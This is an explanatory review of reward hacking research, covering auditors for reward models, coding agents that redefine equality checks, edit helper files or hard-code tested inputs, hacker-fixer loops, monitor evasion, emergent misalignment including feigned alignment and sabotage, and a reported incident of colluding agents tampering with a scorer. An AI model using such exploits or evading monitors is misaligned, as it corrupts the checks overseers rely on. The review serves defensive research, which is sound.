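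Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are simply good, so the researchers needed a way to choose examples of exploits. They gave each answer a suspicion score

$$S=(1-C)\,G$$

where $G$ measures how far the answer outscores the one people preferred. The other term, $C$, compares two directions in the space of activations: from the rejected answer to the Hacker's, and from the rejected answer to the preferred one. An answer looks suspicious if it gets an unusually high score by moving in a different direction from the preferred answer.

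The researchers then froze the Auditor and trained an ordinary policy. They multiplied each reward by $A^{\gamma}$, where $A$ is the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine and $\gamma$ controls how severe the penalty is. With $\gamma=2$, an answer keeps 81% of its reward if $A$ is 0.9 and 4% if $A$ is 0.2.

Three tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, compared this method with Adv-RM and with retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers:

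| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward model | Adv-RM | Retrained on the Hacker's answers | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer) | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Gaming visible coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Average length of a summary, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |

All three defences reduced exploitation, and the Auditor worked best. It also kept most of the benefit of ordinary training. For example, the policy's helpfulness score was 78.6, compared with 79.2 with the ordinary reward model and 72.8 with Adv-RM. Beigi and colleagues argue that Adv-RM does less well here because its two reward models share the biases of their training data. If people prefer flattery, both models will reward it and their scores will differ little.

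The paper attributes the Auditor's lead over retraining to its continuous monitoring during training, but the Auditor is also frozen during training, so the policy might find its errors too in a longer run. A more convincing explanation is that the reward model's activations contain information that its final score leaves out. Among high-scoring answers, the reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits, while the Auditor's averaged 0.89 and 0.21.

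The same study offers some evidence that rewarding one exploit can encourage other bad behavior. When a Hacker was trained only to game coding tests, its rate of sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. These figures may overstate the usual effect because the Hacker, unlike an ordinary policy, also earned reward for evading a detector.

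The defence also generalised, but mainly to similar exploits. An Auditor trained on sycophancy cut the average summary from 347 tokens to 178, nearly as short as with an Auditor trained on length. The same Auditor reduced test gaming only from 61% to 48%, whereas one trained on test gaming reduced it to 20%. Developers would therefore still need examples of each broad kind of exploit.

### Who judged the answers

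Each of these results depends on who or what decided that an answer was good:

| Study | Judge of true quality |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues; Wolf and colleagues; Aouad and colleagues | A larger reward model |
| Bukharin and colleagues | People and two language models for the attacks on leading reward models; language models and a reward model for the trained policies |
| Tamber and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash |
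| Beigi and colleagues | Factual questions, hidden coding tests, word overlap with reference summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-4o |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Correct answers to mathematics problems |

None of these studies had people judge the trained policies, though Bukharin and colleagues did have people judge their attacks. Their gold model was Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, one of the three models they had successfully attacked. It may still score policies trained against a different reward model fairly, because exploits hardly transferred between reward models. But a high score from it shows only that the policy did well on a second fallible model.

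Experiments with a gold model also cannot test the missing-answer argument, which concerns mistaken labels, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their setup leaves out the gap between people's labels and what people really want.

Beigi and colleagues' sycophancy test comes closer, because it measures whether a policy sticks to a correct answer rather than whether a user likes the reply. Their method did well on it, but they had checked the Auditor's examples of genuine answers against separate quality measures for each task, so some of the correct answers came from outside the preference labels. They noted that faults in the preference data itself might need a different remedy.

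## What helps when the reward comes from tests and programs?

Much recent training uses no reward model. Instead, a program runs the policy's work and returns the reward, so methods such as Adv-RM, which retrain the reward model on bad answers, don't apply. Developers can still search for ways to cheat the program and fix the flaws they find. In experiments from 2026, this greatly reduced hacking when the fixes came early, but it did not stop a policy that had already learned to cheat.

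### How a policy cheats a program

As Gui describes, developers often build coding tasks from bugs that someone has already fixed, using tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. Deleting a failing test is the crudest way to pass without working out a fix. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, built 256 coding tasks with several subtler weaknesses. In some, the policy could not edit the tests but could edit a helper file that compared results with the expected ones. In others, the submitted code could redefine what counted as equal, so that every comparison succeeded.

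Other policies look for existing answers. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that, during training, retrieved published fixes from a project's history and copied missing functions from leftover build files.

A policy can also write code that handles only the tested cases. One of Lu and colleagues' tasks gave a number $a$ and asked for

$$\max_{1\le b<a}\gcd(a\oplus b,\;a\mathbin{\&}b)$$

Here $\oplus$ and $\&$ are two ways of combining numbers bit by bit, and gcd is the greatest common divisor. The visible tests used only $a=3$ and $a=7$, for which the answer is 1. The policy returned 1 for every number of the form $2^k-1$ and passed, although the correct answer for 15 is 5.

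More labels can correct a reward model, but a test suite isn't trained on labels, so somebody has to change its code, add tests or stop the policy from reaching certain files.

Some developers add a learned monitor, such as Beigi and colleagues' Auditor, but a model can learn to exploit it as it would any learned grader. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda trained a small model on coding problems whose tests it could overwrite. The model learned to evade accurate monitors, for example by surrounding its hacks with explanations. Simulated monitors that erred at random 30% of the time gave the model no pattern to exploit, and they suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training.

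### Searching for exploits and repairing them

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for flaws in benchmark checkers with three language-model agents. A hacker tries to pass the checker without doing the task, a fixer changes the checker to block the trick, and a solver confirms that legitimate solutions still pass. The hacker then attacks the repaired checker.

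Let $V(a)$ be 1 if the checker accepts an attempt $a$ and 0 if it rejects it. If $B$ contains the attempts that do not do the task and $G$ the attempts that do, the aim is

$$\min_{V}\;\max_{a\in B}\;V(a)\quad\text{with}\quad V(s)=1\;\text{ for every } s\in G$$

This resembles the min-max formula for adversarial training, except that the outer step edits a program instead of training a network. The condition on $G$ is necessary because a checker that rejects everything would be impossible to hack.

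Someone also has to decide which attempts belong in $B$. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) compared supposed exploits with the published fixes. When the attacking model had not seen the fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the fix itself. An audit without this comparison would overcount hackable tasks, and a fixer that relied on it might block correct work.

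Zhong and colleagues told leading models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks and counted 323 (16%) as hackable. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reported the same number of successful hacks but counted 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%) as hackable, so the share of hackable tasks is approximate.

The repairs helped more on some tasks than on others. On KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics chips, the success rate of publicly known exploits fell from 62% to 0%. On Terminal Bench, a varied set of command-line tasks, it fell only from 50% to 39%. Much of the difference is probably because all the KernelBench tasks in the study used the same checking code, so one repair could protect every task.

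Zeng and colleagues did better on Terminal Bench by first moving the checker into a separate environment and copying across only the files that the task was supposed to produce. They then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair with a fairly weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and tested the results against stronger ones. These are the success rates for Claude Opus 5 when told to cheat on 102 tasks:

| What the attacker knew | Original checker | After isolation | After isolation and repairs |
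|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Publicly documented exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The checker's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Isolation accounted for most of the improvement against attackers who could not see the checker. It is a standard security measure that can be used without first finding an exploit. It helped very little against an attacker who could read the checker's code. Nearly all the improvement in that case came from repeatedly searching for exploits and fixing them, and most attacks still succeeded afterward.

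The hacker kept finding new exploits as the fixer removed old ones. On one task, the hacker disabled a comparison function that the checker had imported from a software library. The fixer wrote a new function, and the hacker overwrote that too. Later attacks made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early. All three of Opus 5's attacks failed after the final repair, but all three succeeded against a version that the fixer had repaired only once, based on attacks collected in advance. Image researchers found the same weakness in defences trained on a fixed list of attacks.

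The repairs reduced honest performance only slightly. Opus 5 solved 93% of its honest attempts before the repairs and 91% after them. When Zeng and colleagues left out the steps that check each repair, it solved only 71%. They did not train a policy in the repaired environments, so their results show how easily a model can cheat when told to, but not how often it would learn to cheat.

### Repairing environments during training

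Lu and colleagues trained policies starting from a model with 4 billion parameters. They showed it 8,000 honest solutions and 3,000 hacks, then ran reinforcement learning for 160 steps. Whenever an attempt passed in a suspicious way, a larger model tried to repair the environment for later steps. The attempt itself kept its reward, so the policy had no immediate incentive to disguise what it had done.

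The training method compares several attempts at the same task. It strengthens or weakens each one according to its advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts cheat, one solves the task honestly, and all five earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. Each of the five has an advantage of about 1.5, so cheating gets four times as much reinforcement in total as honest work. Once a repair blocks the cheats, the honest attempt's advantage rises to about 3.9 and the cheats' advantage falls to about −0.3.

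An average of 36.9% of attempts during training were hacks without repairs, compared with 0.06% with repairs that also spread to similar tasks. Lu and colleagues then tested the policies on new, unrepaired tasks. The policy trained without repairs hacked in 83% of attempts, and the one trained with them in none, so the repairs had prevented a tendency to hack as well as blocking particular hacks. The policy trained with repairs also found at least one correct solution in eight attempts on 47% of the tasks, compared with 22% for the policy trained without them.

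Repairing each task separately before training hardly helped, because the untrained policy exposed the weaknesses of only nine tasks. But applying those early fixes to similar tasks protected 192 of the 256 tasks and reduced hacking to 0.05%. The amount of hacking therefore depended more on how many tasks were protected than on when, although repairs during training led to more solved tasks and fixed weaknesses that the early search had missed.

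The timing of repairs mattered a great deal, because repairing tasks after the policy had learned to cheat removed its opportunities to cheat but not its tendency to. In one run, Lu and colleagues began repairs when the policy was already hacking in 88% of its training attempts. Hacking on the training tasks stopped within two steps, but after 80 steps the policy still hacked in 86% of attempts on unrepaired tasks. The run used one small model that had seen examples of hacking before reinforcement learning began, so larger models may respond differently.

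Companies use similar methods at a much larger scale. In *MiMo-V2.6*, the developers repeated their search and clean-up until the hack agent found no more exploits, and confirmed hacks then stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final training run. Those hacks also earned no reward, so we cannot attribute the low figure to the repairs alone.

Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month in April 2026 and flagged more than 10% of them for reward hacking, broken tasks or other faults. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings as false alarms and that some flawed environments still get through. It wrote in a later assessment that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

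### How cheating spreads

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025, reported that cheating in training can lead to misalignment as well as bad code. This gives developers a reason not to tolerate cheating even if they could accept some bad code. The researchers taught a pretrained model about known hacks, either with invented documents or with hints in its prompt. They then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew to be exploitable.

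The model learned to hack and began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to sabotage safety research. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, which, unlike a jailbreak, does not require an attacker.

After ordinary safety training, which rewards good answers to chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in similar conversations but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the hacking.

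The study's other remedy was inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that presents hacking as acceptable and remove it afterwards. The model still learns to hack, but the hacking no longer makes it misbehave elsewhere. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats with permission is following instructions, so it doesn't learn to disregard its developers' wishes in general.

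*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a publicly available model, using 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. The evaluations included one scenario where the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague. Models that learned to hack became more misaligned, but hacking models that had been told "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" scored about the same as models that never learned to hack. Training on a patched version of the environment also kept misalignment low, which supports the case for repairing environments.

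The researchers also tried to convey the same message before the model learned to hack, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents, so its answers about hacking poorly predicted how later training would change it.

The evidence on inoculation prompting is mixed. Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no measurable benefit. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models hacked almost all the time while an instruction pointed to the loophole, and almost never after the researchers removed the instruction. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic used the technique to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but says it only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement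 learning.

### What came from robustness research

The hacker-fixer loop is the remedy closest to robustness research. It searches for failures, repairs them and searches again, and its designers tested it against attackers who could read the defence. Ziqian Zhong and Aditi Raghunathan, who worked on both papers about the loop, had earlier created ImpossibleBench with Nicholas Carlini. Jose and Stastny based their environment on ImpossibleBench.

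Most of the other remedies come from outside adversarial robustness research. Isolating a checker, locking its files and deleting leaked answers are ordinary computer security. Lu and colleagues looked for special-cased solutions by running several passing programs on new inputs and checking where their outputs differed, a software-testing method called differential fuzzing. On 32 tasks with too few tests, this method and the extra tests it produced reduced hacking from 22.3% to 2.1%. Inoculation prompting involves no search for failures and leaves the exploit in place.

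None of these experiments made a policy more resistant to adversarial prompts and then measured whether it hacked less. They support applying a technique and a lesson from robustness research to environment design, but they provide no evidence that a robust policy has better objectives.

### Agents that studied their scorer

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark with an automated scorer. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model involved was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

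Greenblatt and two METR staff members found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, used an unauthorized message board to share ways to cheat. About 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had accidentally been given impossible tasks.

Within four hours, the agents had found a general way to produce the expected answers. They kept working because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got those answers. In their recorded reasoning, the most common motive for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. A less common motive was to find solutions to particular tasks, and Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

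Searching the scorer for exploits might not have revealed that some tasks were impossible. An agent with an impossible task can succeed only by cheating, so the remedy is to check that each task has an honest solution, as Anthropic now asks its outside evaluators to do. The agents also went far beyond the files and tests that a hacker-fixer loop normally examines. They cheated even though they believed the scorer was strict, and many tried to make the cheating look legitimate. The scorer was not actually strict, so the incident cannot show whether a strict one would have stopped them.

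The investigators studied the agents' behaviour over about a week, not the training that had produced it, and they had no comparison group trained in repaired environments. In a more controlled test, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments known to be hackable. The model then attacked simulated computer systems in tests based partly on the Hugging Face incident, and it tampered with its own reward in other tests. It had not misbehaved to this degree before the training. Training in hackable environments can therefore produce behaviour like that of OpenAI's agents, although nobody has shown that it did so in July.

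## Does adversarial training for high reliability change goals or fix mistakes?

Adversarial training leaves the standard of good behaviour unchanged, unlike repairs to a training environment. Redwood Research tried it in 2021 and 2022 as practice for aligning more dangerous systems. The training fixed some of a model's mistakes, mostly ones similar to those its attackers had already found. It gave almost no evidence about goals, because the model's failures were misunderstandings.

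### An injury filter for fan fiction

The announcement, *Redwood Research's current project*, credited Paul Christiano with suggesting a similar project. The researchers wanted a system that would never do one particular forbidden thing, whatever the input. Ziegler told Filan that they chose something only people could check because real catastrophes will probably have no precise definition either. If the check had been automatic, they might also have come to rely on running it far more often than anyone could ask a person.

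"Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability" focused on injuries in stories, which people can easily recognize. The system read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. The new sentence was not allowed to describe a person or animal being injured, or reveal that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted as an injury, including illness and death.

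A language model trained on fan fiction wrote the sentences. Ziegler and colleagues then trained a smaller model, the classifier, to estimate the probability that a sentence introduced an injury. The system drew sentences from the language model until the classifier accepted one, stopping after 100 attempts if it accepted none.

The classifier accepted a sentence only if it estimated the probability of an injury at below about 0.2%. The researchers chose this threshold by having people compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, and made the filter as strict as they could without noticeably lowering quality. Readers preferred the filtered sentence about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The filter also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but this barely lowered quality because a story can continue in many good ways. Ziegler doubted that a filter could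 be this strict on a task with fewer good answers. For example, a coding assistant would be much less useful if it discarded a quarter of its correct repairs.

On ordinary stories, most of the reduction in injuries came from the filter's strict threshold. Filtering at that threshold cut the share of sentences that introduced an injury from 2.4% to an estimated 0.003%, before any adversarial training.

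Estimating that rate took some care, because violent prompts give the filter more chances to fail. If the classifier accepts only one in twenty continuations of a sword fight, the system has to draw about twenty sentences, and any of them might be an injury that the classifier misses. Ziegler and colleagues therefore gave more weight to prompts with few acceptable continuations:

$$\hat F=\frac{\sum c(x,y)/p(x)}{\sum 1/p(x)}$$

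The sums run over the sentences $y$ that the classifier accepted. $p(x)$ is the share of continuations of prompt $x$ that the classifier accepts, and $c(x,y)$ is 1 if the sentence introduces an injury and 0 otherwise. An accepted sentence from the sword fight prompt counts twenty times as much as one from a prompt whose continuations all pass.

### Three rounds of attack

In the first round, contractors wrote their own prompts and final sentences. They could check the classifier's score as they worked and submit a text once its score fell below 5%, if they believed it still described an injury.

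Next, the researchers had GPT-3, a larger language model, reword the successful attacks. They kept the versions the classifier accepted, and people checked which of these still described an injury.

In the last round, contractors used a special tool to edit texts that contained an injury. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the score. Clicking on a word opened a menu of plausible replacements, starting with those that would lower the score most. The contractor then had to choose one that left the injury in place, a judgment no program could make reliably.

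The researchers trained a new classifier after each round, using all the attacks collected so far. Each time, they removed as many ordinary examples as they added adversarial ones, so a larger training set cannot explain the results. They then measured how long contractors took, on average, to find a new failure:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
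| After all three rounds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time it took to find a failure, with or without the tool. Some observers had hoped for much more, wanting failures to become practically impossible for an unaided person to find. The researchers' early impression was that the tool made attacks about ten times as fast, but it helped less than that.

Deliberately searching for failures was still far cheaper than testing at random. The researchers estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier in randomly drawn stories would have cost about $10,000 in labelling, while a contractor using the tool could find one for about $8. Most of that saving came from having a person look for failures, because contractors without the tool needed only seven minutes more to find one.

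The final classifier also resisted most attacks aimed at the earlier classifiers, and the attacks that fooled it usually fooled the earlier ones too. Its remaining failures had therefore mostly been there from the start. At least for this model, this is evidence against the sceptics' conjecture that adversarial training creates new failures as it removes old ones.

The remaining failures also seemed milder, although this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten attacks on each classifier. In the worst of the ten attacks on the original classifier, a character learns that his injured hand is the only one he has. The worst attack on the final classifier implies that a character's father had already died.

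The researchers measured no improvement on ordinary stories. In a test of about 100,000 sentences, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, and one intermediate version missed 3. These counts are too small to rule out a real difference, but the classifiers also performed about equally well at looser thresholds, where they missed many more injuries, so any benefit was probably small. The test may have covered a narrow range of injuries, because a sorting mistake meant that the story-writing model was trained mainly on stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy.

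The final system had an estimated failure rate of 0.002%. At that rate, 300 million outputs would contain more than 6,000 injuries. Supporters of the project had hoped for a rate closer to one in ten billion, or better.

### What the classifier had learned

Redwood at first presented these results as a success, then publicly corrected itself after criticism. Years later, in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris, who helped start Redwood, said that it had felt pressure to "project strength" because it was competing with Anthropic for staff, and that he regretted this.

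In their reassessment, the researchers reported that the classifier had barely learned from its adversarial examples. With an ordinary 50% cut-off instead of the strict threshold, it classified more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although people had labelled about two-thirds of them injurious.

The strict threshold probably explains why attacks still took twice as long. If training raises a text's score from 0.1% to 0.3%, the filter starts rejecting it, even though the classifier still rates it as almost certainly harmless. Training could raise the scores of such texts slightly without teaching the classifier to recognize the injuries in them.

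A Redwood researcher then used the tool to produce a blatant failure in about 40 minutes. In it, a character's eyes explode and he dies on the spot, and the sentence then trails off into irrelevant phrases about patrol boats and spying. The classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%. The contractors' average of 26 minutes isn't comparable, because most of the failures they found were much less clear-cut.

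The instructions encouraged contractors to write hints and ambiguities, because they were supposed to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. Few of the adversarial examples contained blatant injuries, so it isn't surprising that the classifier still missed some. Ziegler told Filan he wished the team had trained the classifier on a wide definition of injury and tested it on a narrower one, which would have left a margin of safety.

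The researchers also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognizing the attackers' style. Many contractors had found a simple trick and used it repeatedly, and the researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks. Style would have been a useful clue because people had labelled 62% of the rewrites used in training injurious, but only 10% of the ordinary training examples. A classifier that was more likely to flag anything that read like a rewrite would catch more attacks without being any better at recognizing injuries.

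This would explain why attacks took longer while performance on ordinary stories stayed the same, but the researchers only suspected it and did not test it. One test would be to rewrite harmless sentences with the same tricks and see how many more of them the classifier rejected.

They proposed collecting attacks in many small batches and retraining after each one. Once the classifier rejected everything that looked like an attack, contractors would have to write injuries that looked like ordinary fiction, and the classifier could catch those only by understanding them. This is plausible, but if Tseng and colleagues' Go experiments are any guide, more rounds might have improved the classifier without making it reliable.

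### Failing to notice an injury

Better results would still have been weak evidence about goals, because a classifier that accepts an injurious sentence has usually failed to understand it. For example, a reader needs to know some biology to recognize that a sentence in which someone's mitochondria are set free describes an injury. Even a model trying its hardest to prevent injuries might let this sentence through.

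Redwood's main lesson was that the failures came from a lack of capability and had nothing to do with intent. The researchers could have improved their results simply by using a much bigger model, but that would have taught them little about alignment.

A reader of the reassessment tried the exploding-eyes example on GPT-3, which missed the injury when asked directly but found it when told to go through the text step by step. That fits the view that greater ability would have corrected such mistakes anyway. The researchers replied that they had designed the example to fool their own classifier, so they would expect a different model to get it right. They said the relevant test would be to attack GPT-3 with the same tools and see how long it took to fool it. They expected larger models to do substantially better but remain vulnerable, since even the best models of the time misunderstood many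 things that people find obvious.

The distinction between capability and intent matters less if the classifier is a guard against another model. Ziegler explained that the attack times were meant to show how hard it would be for a writer trying to cause an injury to get one past the filter. Such a writer could exploit the filter's mistakes, just as a policy can exploit a reward model's. Making the filter more robust would then reduce the harm a misaligned writer could do without changing its goals. In this respect, the project is more like hardening a grader than changing a policy's goals.

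Supporters also defended the project as practice. A capable model can easily recognize an injury, but ordinary training still leaves rare failures, and supporters expected the same to be true of avoiding deliberate harm. Developers would need to build the skills and institutions for finding such failures before the stakes were high. One supporter conceded that working on honest mistakes made the project less useful, but by a factor of about two rather than a hundred.

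### Catastrophes that take skill

The researchers proposed that future projects use tasks in which only a capable model can cause a catastrophe. Their example was an AI that hacks into the data centre where it runs and shows its operators false data so that nothing looks wrong, which an AI would not do by misreading a sentence.

The researchers suggested two changes to their task. Only vivid descriptions would count as injuries, and the final system would be the writing model itself, trained to avoid injuries without a filter. A very weak model would then be safe because it could hardly ever produce a vivid description of a wound by chance. A model that did produce one would have to have learned something about how people describe injuries, so it should also be able to learn to avoid them.

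Avoiding a catastrophe that takes skill to cause requires no extra ability, since the AI only has to refrain. Redwood considered this a major reason for optimism about alignment. But the AI also has to be disposed to refrain, and adversarial training would have to instil a disposition that holds in situations the developers had not thought to search.

The modified story task probably would not separate skill from motive cleanly. Ziegler said in his interview with Filan that even a narrow definition of injury would not require failures to be coherent or deliberate. A model that writes a gruesome end to a sword fight may just be continuing the story as most authors would. The coding assistant would be a better subject, because deleting a failing test and then reporting a fix takes several steps towards the same goal.

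Redwood did not run the experiment, because changing the task and training the writer would have meant starting almost from scratch. The team moved to simpler problems where a program could check for the forbidden behaviour, but made less progress than it had wanted and stopped after several months. Nobody appears to have published a test of the modified story task since, and Open Philanthropy was still asking for research on competent violations in 2025.

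Some later experiments reduced skilled misbehaviour by other means. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught models written principles against covert action, and Lu and colleagues fixed the environments in which a policy could cheat. Neither team used Redwood's method of repeatedly attacking a model and training it on its failures, so their results don't show that the method would work.

### How much the failure proves

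The researchers argued that their disappointing results did not show that adversarial training fails. They had used a small model and few adversarial examples, rarely updated the model, and rewarded their contractors for ambiguous attacks, and any of these choices could explain the results. This is a fair account of that experiment, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect a better one to succeed, because the team's simpler follow-up tasks avoided some of these problems and still went slowly.

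In 2023, critics said the failure had been predictable, given how little success researchers had had in defending image classifiers. Redwood was attempting the harder problem of withstanding any text an attacker could write. The critics thought it would have saved time and money by reading more and getting more advice from robustness specialists. They also thought the team needed a new idea before taking on the problem, though they didn't object to the choice of problem itself.

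A machine-learning academic who had advised the follow-up work replied that every ambitious project that fails looks doomed in hindsight. He thought the problem was well chosen and blamed the execution. He said the team had taken on two difficulties at once, unrestricted attacks and a definition of failure that only people could apply. It could have started with unrestricted attacks alone and found out within a month or two whether its methods worked. He also recalled that the team had once spent weeks stuck on a difficulty that the literature already covered, which partly supports the critics.

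Other commenters thought image classifiers were the wrong comparison. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere had already paid people to write text that fooled a model, then trained on that text. Redwood's project differed mainly in trying to make its classifier more reliable. One member of the team reported fooling a Meta model by hand in about ten minutes, but needing the rewriting tool to fool Redwood's classifier. This is only an anecdote about two models that did different tasks, but it suggests that Redwood's classifier was fairly robust for its time.

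The project seems to have had little influence on later defences. Shlegeris noted that it closely resembled recent work on classifiers that detect jailbreaks, including Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. He asked Ethan Perez, a researcher familiar with that work, whether Redwood's paper had helped, and Perez said it had not, or not very much.

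## Can adversarially chosen training situations prevent goal misgeneralization?

Redwood's experiment revealed little about goals because its classifier mostly failed by misunderstanding stories. Experiments with simple games are more informative. An adversary that chooses training situations can stop an agent from learning the wrong goal if the adversary can reach situations where pursuing the wrong goal earns less reward than pursuing the intended one, and if the reward is correct in those situations. So far researchers have shown this only in small simulated mazes. The closest experiments on language models used no adversary, but they suggest that a few examples of the right kind can have more effect than a lot of other training.

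### An agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game with computer-generated levels. The player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

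An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and measured how often this happens. Their agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels, while a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. In one level, it kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

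The agent might have been trying to reach the wall rather than to go right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the agent's critic, the part that predicts future reward, gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was present made no clear difference to its predictions, so inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have given the wrong answer.

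### Two ways to fail

Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, distinguished two ways a system can fail in a new situation. Its capabilities may not carry over, so it breaks, or they may carry over while its objective does not. He therefore treated robustness as having two dimensions and concluded that more of it is not always better, because people may prefer a system with the wrong objective to get confused in new situations rather than stay competent.

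Shah and colleagues produced both failures in one agent. It earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and it had learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it navigated well but kept following the partner, even though its observations showed that it was losing reward, and it did far worse than an agent moving at random.

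The distinction is harder to apply to an image classifier. Commenters on *2-D Robustness* disagreed about whether misreading a picture of a panda is purely a capability failure, since one could also say that the classifier failed at the objective of labelling pandas. The difference matters in practice for agents that plan. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that as an agent gets better at predicting the results of its actions, it will make fewer incompetent mistakes, but if its learned idea of reward is biased, it will also pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

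### Why correct rewards and small perturbations don't help

The reward in CoinRun was correct. Shah and colleagues explain the failure by noting that training selects policies by their scores on the training data. If a policy that seeks the coin and one that runs right earn the same reward on every training level, the reward cannot favour either. Which one results depends on chance and on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to find some solutions more readily than others. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general lemma that training in an environment ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

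More training on ambiguous levels can make goal misgeneralization worse. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026) analyses an idealized model that mixes several fixed policies and adjusts only how often it uses each. Training gradually eliminates every policy that earns less than the best. If two policies tie for the best reward and one starts with a larger share, its lead keeps growing as long as some worse policy remains. By this reasoning, if running right is slightly easier to learn at first, training on levels that reward both goals equally will increase its lead.

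Ordinary robustness training has the same blind spot. In the min-max formula, the set of allowed changes $\mathcal{S}$ usually contains small changes to pixels, and no such change moves the coin. If $V(\pi,x)$ is the reward that a policy $\pi$ earns in a level with appearance $x$, then

$$V(\pi_{\text{coin}},\,x+\delta)=V(\pi_{\text{right}},\,x+\delta)\quad\text{for every }\delta\in\mathcal{S}$$

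provided both policies cope with the change equally well. An attack might get the agent to misread an enemy and die, and training would correct that. The agent would then reach the end of the level more reliably, with its goal unchanged.

Larger changes to the levels are no better if they leave the coin where it is. CoinRun's levels vary widely, but training on 100,000 of them did not teach the agent to seek the coin. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The allowed changes need to include situations where the two goals lead to different behavior.

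### A worked example

Suppose a game has 1,000 levels, with the coin at the end in 995 of them and somewhere else in the other five. Collecting the coin earns a reward of 1. An agent that seeks the coin earns 1 in every level, while an agent that runs to the end earns 1 in 995 levels and 0 in the other five, assuming it never hits a misplaced coin by accident.

A policy's regret in a level $\ell$ is the difference between the best reward that any policy could earn there and what this policy earns:

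$$G(\pi,\ell)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\ell)-V(\pi,\ell)$$

The end-runner's average regret is $5/1000=0.005$, so it looks almost perfect. Its worst-case regret is 1, the highest possible.

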